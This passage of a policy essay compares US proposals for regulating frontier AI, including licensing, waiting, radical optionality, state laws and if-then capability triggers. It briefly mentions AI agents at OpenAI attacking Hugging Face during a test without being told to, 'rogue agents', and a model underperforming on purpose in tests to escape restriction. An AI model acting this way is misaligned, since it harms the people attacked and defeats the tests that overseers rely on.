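Amodei goes further in his September essay, but he says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wants governments to require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees, who would check whether a company followed its own safety practices. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

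In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made his proposals more specific, setting out five principles for legislation and calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei suggests CAISI, under its new name, as the agency but gives no values for the thresholds. The most ambitious part of his plan therefore depends on a centre that is short of money and legal authority.

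In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned rather than wait for a perfect bill. Most of the proposal's details come from *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which OpenAI had published in June.

Some people want much stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, responded to a Senate roadmap on AI by calling for licensing of the most advanced general-purpose systems. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

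| Who is asking | Main request | Could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Process rules such as registration, risk assessment and incident reports | No |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing AI development later, if necessary | Not on the strength of this request |
| OpenAI | Mandatory testing and incident reports for a handful of laboratories | Not under its June blueprint |
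| Amodei, by November 2026 | Mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Licensing of the most advanced systems | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Casar and Sanders | Permanent ban on superintelligent AI | Yes |

### Rules that protect large firms

One objection is that rules written by people who understand little about AI will entrench the largest developers. Filling in a risk assessment costs about the same whether a company has a billion users or none, so it burdens small firms more. Legislators who cannot tell which requirements matter may also copy into law whatever the largest companies already do.

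Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are light, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome practices on their list. This partly supports the objection, because if the incumbents would follow these practices anyway, the rules add costs mainly for newcomers.

A better reply is to exempt companies far from the frontier, as Lehane proposes. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies. But drafting a good exemption takes expertise. DeepSeek's cheap training run showed how quickly a threshold based on cost can go out of date, and a threshold based on capability requires somebody to measure capabilities.

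Casper and colleagues defend cost and computing thresholds as a stopgap until agencies can evaluate models well. They argue that a badly drawn registration rule would, at worst, make a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. That seems right, but a badly drawn licensing rule could keep a competitor off the market for years, so the risk of drawing a rule badly is a much stronger objection to licensing.

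### Developers who ask for rules

The other objection concerns motives. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when he called for a slower pace. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of its intention.

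A developer can have selfish reasons for wanting a rule and still be sincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better if both cooperated but is afraid to go first. A company in that position has good reason to want a law that also binds its rivals. Anthropic's behaviour fits this. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

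Examining the rules a company proposes is more useful than guessing at its motives. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that matches OpenAI's June blueprint. The framework's centrepiece is a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. CAISI's staffing would therefore limit the strength of the requirement, and a developer could support it with little fear that it would ever delay a product.

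Amodei's proposals look less convenient for his company, since he would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and would leave developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Strict rules might still suit a company that already spends heavily on safety, and they might achieve less than he hopes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He also writes that Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators the same access as an employee but have given them less. That is a reason to distrust the developers and to replace their promises with legal duties.

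Some groups that do not sell AI models, such as ARI, also want binding rules. ARI would have the government keep the authority to act even if private assessors took over most of the testing. Some people on the other side of the debate have commercial interests too. Casper and colleagues found that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose.

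The objection about motives is more serious when a government lacks expertise, because legislators who cannot judge a clause themselves are more likely to accept the version a company's lawyers drafted. If Congress sets a deadline for CAISI's tests, for example, the developers may end up deciding how much time CAISI gets.

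## The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting accept that governments know little about AI. For that reason, they expect officials to write bad rules, and they doubt the rules would be easy to fix later. Winter and Bullock associate the purest version of this view with Adam Thierer and his phrase "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, a company may release a new product without permission, and the government steps in if the product does harm. Critics have to show that a product is dangerous, whereas licensing requires the company to show that it is safe.

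Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who support a good deal of regulation, make the most detailed case for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI does spread slowly, governments have time to see what goes wrong and respond.

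Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act in the meantime. They favour transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing and bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

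### Which risks are real

In 2010 a biotechnology executive announced "the first life form out of a computer", and Congress held a hearing. Commentators feared that amateurs would build new pathogens at home, and one magazine article described a hypothetical virus aimed at the president's DNA. Neither happened, and a later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, see the same pattern in fears about AI and bioweapons. In 2023 students at MIT without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues later found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia.

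They conclude that nobody had established the marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do. A legislature that banned chatbots because of the MIT exercise might have banned something no more dangerous than an encyclopaedia. But a comparison with a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about the models of 2026. A testing agency with competent staff could repeat the comparison for each new model, so the example supports testing more than it supports waiting.

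Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Until research does the same for AI, they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject. But the astronomers had telescopes to make those measurements, while an agency that cannot examine the most capable models could wait for years and remain just as uncertain about the risk.

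Officials may find it easier to predict what AI will be able to do than how it will affect society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described how AI might develop up to 2026. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened, and few expected chatbots to worsen some users' delusions. This record gives more reason to be cautious about rules based on predicted social harms than to doubt predictions about capabilities.

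### Rules that miss their target

A rule can target a real risk and still do little to reduce it, a problem Guha and colleagues call regulatory mismatch. For example, if terrorists need a laboratory and raw materials as well as instructions, a law about language models may do less to stop them than a law about laboratories and suppliers. Guha and colleagues also warn that goals can conflict, so a rule that demands safety, privacy, accuracy and fairness all at once may be impossible to satisfy. They examined four common proposals and found practical obstacles to each.

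| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need expertise to identify and verify what matters |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Large volume of filings, evasion and coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | Standards are hard to define without knowing how people will use a model | Supervision and enforcement |
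| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Keeping auditors independent |

The first row challenges the view that disclosure is the safe option for a government with little technical knowledge. But an agency that cannot verify disclosures today will still be unable to in five years unless it hires people who can. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the same research, adds that a licensing agency and its standards would take months or years to set up. People who want to act quickly could cite the same delay as a reason to start now.

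The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how a rule can fail to cover the technology people end up using. Record companies feared digital audio tape, which let people copy an album without losing quality. Congress required makers of digital recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. It also imposed royalties of 2 per cent on recorders and 3 per cent on blank media. But the Act defined a recorder by its primary purpose, which left out general-purpose computers, and within a few years people were copying music on computers. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover it, partly because the Rio copied its music from a computer's hard drive.

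The Act was more useless than harmful. Digital tape never caught on with consumers, so the royalties cost them little. Congress knew about computers but deliberately left them out. Its mistake was to regulate a type of device when the concern was copying. A law that defines dangerous AI by the cost of training has a similar weakness. It isn't clear that waiting would have worked better, because by the time the right target was obvious, Napster had arrived and millions of people were sharing music files.

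Narayanan and Kapoor worry that early legal categories can keep a young industry from changing. A legislator might label all of insurance "high-risk", even though an insurer may use AI to read scanned forms as well as to reject claims. If the law distinguishes only between "fully automated" decisions and all others, companies have less reason to invent better kinds of human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to argue for flexible drafting, and say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulation.

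### Rules that are hard to repeal

Nuclear power is the more serious example. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean electricity, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power would have saved. Their claim holds only if lighter rules would have made reactors cheap and utilities would then have built them instead of fossil fuel plants.

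Both steps are open to dispute. American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because changes in safety rules forced utilities to redo half-finished work. But interest rates were also high, construction was often badly managed, and electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast. Utilities were cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize a public backlash, which grew because the people near a plant bore the risk of an accident. If the backlash was the main cause, lighter rules might have made things worse.

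It is also doubtful that the United States regulated nuclear power too early. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1974 after critics complained that it was too close to the companies. Many of the most expensive requirements came in the 1970s or after Three Mile Island. One could as easily read this history as a warning that officials who trust an industry for years will impose expensive rules once they become frightened.

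Rules can also become more rigid as an agency applies them. Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, calls this a "cascade of rigidity". Under a federal law on information security, government software teams are supposed to choose the relevant controls from a list of about 300, but they often have to implement them all. Several layers of managers must approve each launch. Few of them have the expertise to know which controls matter, and none wants to be blamed for skipping one. The result is slower and less secure software.

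Officials' lack of technical understanding is a better argument for waiting than legislators' ignorance, because it applies even to a well-written law. Pahlka was writing about the government's own use of AI, but an examiner who doesn't understand a developer's safety report could just as easily insist on every item in a checklist. Replacing a bad rule is also slow, because federal rulemaking takes four years on average. Pahlka's remedy, however, is to build competence.

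Governments sometimes reverse restrictive policies. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 reply to a critic, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), recounts how courts and later administrations undid the restrictions. Congress can also give a law an expiry date.

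Waiting also has consequences that are hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor mention social media, where regulators acted slowly and researchers still argue about which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. Meanwhile, companies have built their businesses around those algorithms. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, but a law can be written to expire after three years without a repeal.

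### Harms that existing law covers

Much of the law that applies to AI does not mention it. The Food and Drug Administration already supervises AI diagnostic tools as medical devices, and aviation regulators hold AI to the same safety standards as other equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that people who call AI unregulated are looking only for rules about models. Their preferred example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

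The Cruise example supports regulation more than they suggest. California could take away Cruise's licence because the state had required one. No American agency has a comparable statutory power over frontier models.

The Justice Department is trying something like Thierer's approach. In November 2026 it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate cases against people who use AI to break the law, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. Prosecution suits fraud, where there is a culprit, much better than it suits the July attack on Hugging Face, where nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack anyone. Victims can sue, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that liability works poorly when causation is uncertain.

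The argument from slow diffusion also has limits. A review in Jotwell, a legal journal, notes that the argument does not apply to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. To guard against bioweapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials. These measures are sensible, but they require legislation too.

### Ground lost to rivals

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Apart from the security argument, limits on American models can leave American companies worse equipped. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so it turned to Chinese ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributes this to the Trump administration, which had made the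 two developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release.

This is a real drawback, and people who want to block models should take it into account. It matters little for milder rules, because a duty to report incidents does not make a model weaker.

### Who teaches the regulator

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency without its own experts is easy to capture, since it has to ask the companies what is dangerous and what is practical. The companies can influence the rules without drafting them. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that they can shape regulation by influencing which risks get attention, whose expertise counts and which responses look feasible. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that this has already happened, with journalists treating AI developers'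 warnings of extinction as expert testimony and ignoring outside critics.

Ramez Naam, a technologist who wants many competing models in wide use, has a related fear of concentrated power. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam 2026), he describes the remedies that safety advocates propose as a risk factor for totalitarianism. A licensing agency that learned everything from three companies could easily end up protecting them.

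But capture also happens without regulation. The precedents ITWeb cites are the tobacco industry, which worked to weaken public health measures, and a fossil fuel company whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. A government captured by either industry would have done too little. A government that waits also keeps learning about AI from the AI companies it might regulate, through voluntary agreements that those companies can end. Expertise from outside the industry is probably the best protection, with or without regulation.

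### What the Trump administration has done

In its March 2026 legislative framework, the Trump administration calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its Justice Department speaks of promoting "SI innovation without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI.

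In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on notices. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws.

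None of these measures is a statute, and in June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that other states had kept legislating. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to mandate safety testing and leave state laws alone, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting state laws stand if they are more protective.

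The case for waiting does not imply that state laws should be blocked. Fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. But if nobody knows which rules work, letting states try different ones is a way to find out, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour several regulators.

The administration has not consistently left developers alone either. According to a Hoover Institution paper, its June 2026 order on testing models was voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, and Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. Yet within weeks the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay whose author says it does not speak for OpenAI, calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

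According to Narayanan and Kapoor, such orders happen because the president can block a release alone, while resilience requires Congress to find money and many agencies to cooperate, which the federal government does badly. A government that waits without preparing is therefore likely to intervene anyway, and to do so in the "extraordinary" way that Narayanan and Kapoor like least. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers and bypasses normal lawmaking.

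### Which forecasts have held up

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast has held up best. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks they are wrong about safety, accepted in 2026 that they had been right so far about jobs. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. These figures support the forecast less than they seem to, because a technology that eventually transforms the economy may also start slowly. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes that point while largely agreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor's policies.

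Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about where risks arise has fared worse. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that benefits and risks appear when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test at OpenAI. They could reply that isolating a test properly is ordinary engineering, and that OpenAI failed at it. If so, somebody should be checking how developers run their tests, and a policy that concentrates on deployment would miss those tests.

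They have also become more cautious about cyberattacks. In 2025 they expected automated bug-finding to favour defenders. In their 2026 reply they still note that defenders coped with earlier tools that far outperformed unaided humans, but they concede that AI might shift the balance towards attackers and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also acknowledge that attackers need not wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. They still think restrictions achieve little, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But a few months can matter to a hospital with software to patch, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time.

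Some sceptics have changed their minds altogether. One, who had grown more sceptical of AI after GPT-4, wrote in *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, September 2026) that political inaction had been justifiable at first, while nobody knew whether the claims about AI would prove true. A summer of mathematical breakthroughs and rogue agents persuaded him that voters should take control from AI companies immediately.

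The largest disagreement, still unresolved, is over whether AI will soon start improving itself so quickly that arguments from past technologies stop applying. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will happen within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and the time that real-world experiments take, so a better-designed system would not remove them. They add that governments should be ready to change course if this view proves wrong, which would require officials who could recognise when that had happened.

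## The case for building capacity first and holding strict rules in reserve

Winter and Bullock's radical optionality is a plan for being ready to change course, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Governments would hold off on heavy regulation while they built up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
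2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

They openly decline to defend the first assumption. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and says that even a small chance is enough. People who reject the assumption can still support many of the proposals, and Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, want several of the same measures. The assumption matters most for how much a government should spend.

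### Against the market and against precaution

Winter and Bullock agree with libertarians that governments often regulate new technologies badly. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear weapons are, no government will leave it to the market, and a government that has not prepared will probably regulate it harshly or incompetently. A libertarian who expects AI to become that important therefore has a reason to want competent officials.

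The comparison is a little strained, because general-purpose models have thousands of peaceful uses and nuclear weapons have hardly any. Still, the Trump administration's restrictions on two Anthropic models fit the prediction.

The strictest form of the precautionary principle would forbid anything risky until its developer had proved it safe, which would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Some scholars argue more subtly that if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so refusing to build it could cause an infinite loss too. With infinite losses possible either way, the calculation gives no answer. They rely instead on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is weak support, because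 people can only compile such a record if no technology has yet wiped them out.

Other supporters of early rules are more confident that regulators can predict where AI is going and prevent harm before it happens. Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at such predictions, citing the home-taping law. The podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) also raises the danger that Europe's precautionary approach produces rules that its regulators lack the expertise to enforce.

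### How much to spend

The word "radical" refers to the effort and money involved. Winter and Bullock argue that a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify a measure's cost many times over, even with a 95 per cent chance that the money is wasted.

A $100 million programme, ten times CAISI's annual appropriation, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. That cost is at the low end of what Amodei fears from a swarm of AI agents. These figures make it hard to argue that $10 million a year is enough.

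But they do not justify unlimited spending. Few people can test a frontier model, so at some point extra money mostly raises their salaries, and the government could spend it on vaccines or DNA screening instead. A preview version of the essay called for "an almost unlimited amount of money". According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, the published version calls for "an extraordinary amount", which is easier to defend.

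### What governments would do now

The first step is to get information from companies. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them give it to a government agency. Publication lets academics and rival companies look for mistakes, but reports to an agency can include trade secrets and details of dangerous capabilities that a company cannot publish. Reporting also gives the agency practice handling sensitive material before an emergency. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule under Biden, none of the companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

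Once these requirements work, Winter and Bullock would add audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They would also protect whistleblowers at AI companies who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law, because ordinary whistleblower law is little help where releasing a dangerous model is legal. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would fill this gap, and Egan and colleagues support it too.

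For testing, Winter and Bullock propose writing CAISI into law, giving it more money and a wider mandate, and subsidising independent evaluators. They also propose having allied governments share results and assuring developers that exchanging safety information does not break antitrust law.

They also want better protection for model weights, because a government cannot control a model that a foreign state has stolen. The US government would publish detailed voluntary standards for physical and computer security, and could then make compliance a condition of federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does with cybersecurity standards for its suppliers.

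Supporters of this approach think hiring matters most. They argue that a government should employ more good people than its current rules require, so that it has some to spare when a crisis comes.

Finally, Winter and Bullock would let agencies update legal definitions and would keep state laws in place until Congress settles on a federal approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock thought the moratorium unwise partly because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would probably never have repealed it.

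### What California and New York collect

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes what California should do instead. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the motto "trust but verify". They recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, and they supported outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. They thought policymakers could act before harm occurred, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They also warned against using the computing power used in training as the only test for which models to cover.

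SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, follows much of this advice. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

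Neither law lets a state block a model just because it is dangerous. Both are useful for gathering information, though how useful depends on who reads the reports. California sends them to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. Winter and Bullock call the state laws a second-best option and would prefer one federal set of transparency rules, with confidential reports going to a federal agency that can keep them secure. They would also like SB 53's definition to be more flexible. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

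### Three capacities

Egan and colleagues reach similar conclusions from a national security perspective. They want the federal government to have situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Suppose a new model can automate attacks on hospital networks. With situational awareness, officials learn this before release and understand what it means. With policy agility, they know which legal powers apply and can use them within weeks. With incident response, agencies and companies know who does what if an attack happens anyway.

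The US government falls furthest short on agility, because its rules take years to write and models change within months. In the 180 days between Trump's executive order on AI in January 2025 and the action plan it commissioned, the length of software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues therefore propose that a standing group of agencies write playbooks in advance, setting out which powers the government could use in different scenarios. The playbooks would need constant revision, but the government went eight years without substantially revising the plan for responding to cyber incidents that it published in 2016.

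They also want a plan for making companies share information if voluntary cooperation breaks down. One developer's lawyers reportedly advised it against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. The obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Its authorisation lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when Egan and colleagues completed their study.

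### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a more precise way to hold a rule in reserve. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People agree in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. In his main example, the capability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is ensuring that ordinary users can't easily get that help. Companies can adopt these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

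A rule held in reserve is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on whether the danger is close. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever help a novice build a weapon can accept the rule because they expect it never to restrict anybody.

To see how this might work, imagine a law based on UK AISI's simulated attack on a network. If a model completes the attack often enough, then its developer must limit access to vetted defenders for 90 days, so that software companies have time to fix vulnerabilities. Testers run ten attempts. The legislature has to decide how many successes should trigger the restriction. Suppose it wants to catch a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but leave alone a weaker one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If each attempt is independent, the choice looks like this:

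| Trigger, out of ten attempts | Chance of catching the stronger model | Chance of restricting the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 97% | 65% |
| At least two successes | 85% | 26% |
| At least three successes | 62% | 7% |

No row in the table is very good. With 100 attempts and a trigger of 20 successes, both kinds of mistake would happen about 1 per cent of the time or less, so an office with more computing power can enforce a fairer rule. But more attempts would not help the legislature judge whether a 30 per cent success rate in a simulation is dangerous. A model that underperforms in tests could also still escape the restriction.

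### Who decides that the moment has come

Winter and Bullock say little about when a government should stop preparing and start regulating. They leave the decision to the "appropriate authorities", and Bullock concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough. This gap matters because people who disagree about the risks today will probably disagree about whether a worrying test result justifies regulation.

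An if-then law settles part of the dispute before anyone knows which company it will hurt. But someone still has to run the test and announce the result. In the United States that would probably be CAISI, whose officials now report informally to the White House. CAISI would be an obvious target for pressure from a president who wanted to spare a favoured company or punish another.

Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI if powerful chips spread widely, better algorithms make dangerous models cheap to train, or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Because researchers understand AI development poorly, officials may not be able to tell when they are about to pass the point of no return. Barnett therefore recommends erring on the side of caution, with measures that he says would cost relatively little today.

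This narrows the difference between radical optionality and regulating early. If nobody can tell when the last safe moment to act is, a government that wants to keep its options has to act well before it, and some of those actions will restrict companies. One sensible response is to set several triggers. A single success in ten attempts might trigger only a larger test, while 20 in 100 would trigger restrictions on the release. Doctors similarly follow up a positive result on a cheap screening test with a biopsy.

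### Whether the strict rules would ever arrive

AI companies like much of this strategy. Clark writes in Import AI that he agrees with all the recommendations, and OpenAI has proposed a larger role for CAISI. Critics may suspect that companies like it because the strict rules will never come. Bullock's explanation is that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will be better off with a government that can regulate competently and target its rules well. That motive is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a government would ever use its new capacity against the companies.

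Winter and Bullock's argument about Congress makes this worry more serious. If Congress passes so few laws that it could not reverse a bad moratorium, it may be just as unable to pass strict rules when the evidence arrives. The result could resemble UK AISI, which can test models but cannot give developers orders. The obvious remedy is to enact conditional rules now, while they cost companies nothing. Winter and Bullock mention if-then commitments as one way to make rules flexible, but the plan would be much stronger with them at its centre.

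Most of the European experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade, though they considered this very undesirable. They also thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons. Radical optionality can work only if governments prove both forecasts wrong.

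The United States can clearly afford the $59.2 million a year that Egan and colleagues would give CAISI, which is about a twentieth of one per cent of private American investment in AI in 2024. Winter and Bullock are right that their plan is more politically realistic than a treaty banning frontier AI, but that is a low bar. Building government capacity seems to face little opposition but have few determined supporters. Nearly everyone says in public that the government should do more testing, yet Winter and Bullock report that people treat a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for federal evaluations as a way to send a message, with no serious chance of passing.

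If the funding never comes, radical optionality amounts to a case for waiting. The government holds back from strict rules, as the plan advises, but skips the preparation that was supposed to make holding back safe. Anyone who thinks this is the likely outcome has a good reason to prefer imperfect rules now.

### Whether a government could misuse the capacity

Libertarians worry that a government given new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules, tests and better hiring are hardly dangerous powers, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Clark is less sure, and warns in Import AI that a sufficiently motivated government can use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

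Partly for this reason, Winter and Bullock decided against recommending broader emergency powers. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. In a real emergency, a government might need to take some of the same actions. They would also consider limiting officials to AI systems shown to refuse illegal orders.

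Their main safeguard against overzealous agencies is supervision by Congress and the White House, which helps little when the White House is the problem. White House officials have already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Making the agency independent of the president may no longer be possible. According to a reader's comment on Bullock's article, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A law requiring the agency to publish test results, except for dangerous details, would probably help more, because Congress and the public could notice if the results stopped.

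Flexibility also weakens democratic control. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" without a vote can respond quickly, but it takes a decision away from legislators. Winter and Bullock would limit how much power Congress delegates. They add that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret crash programme.

### If dangerous capabilities arrive first

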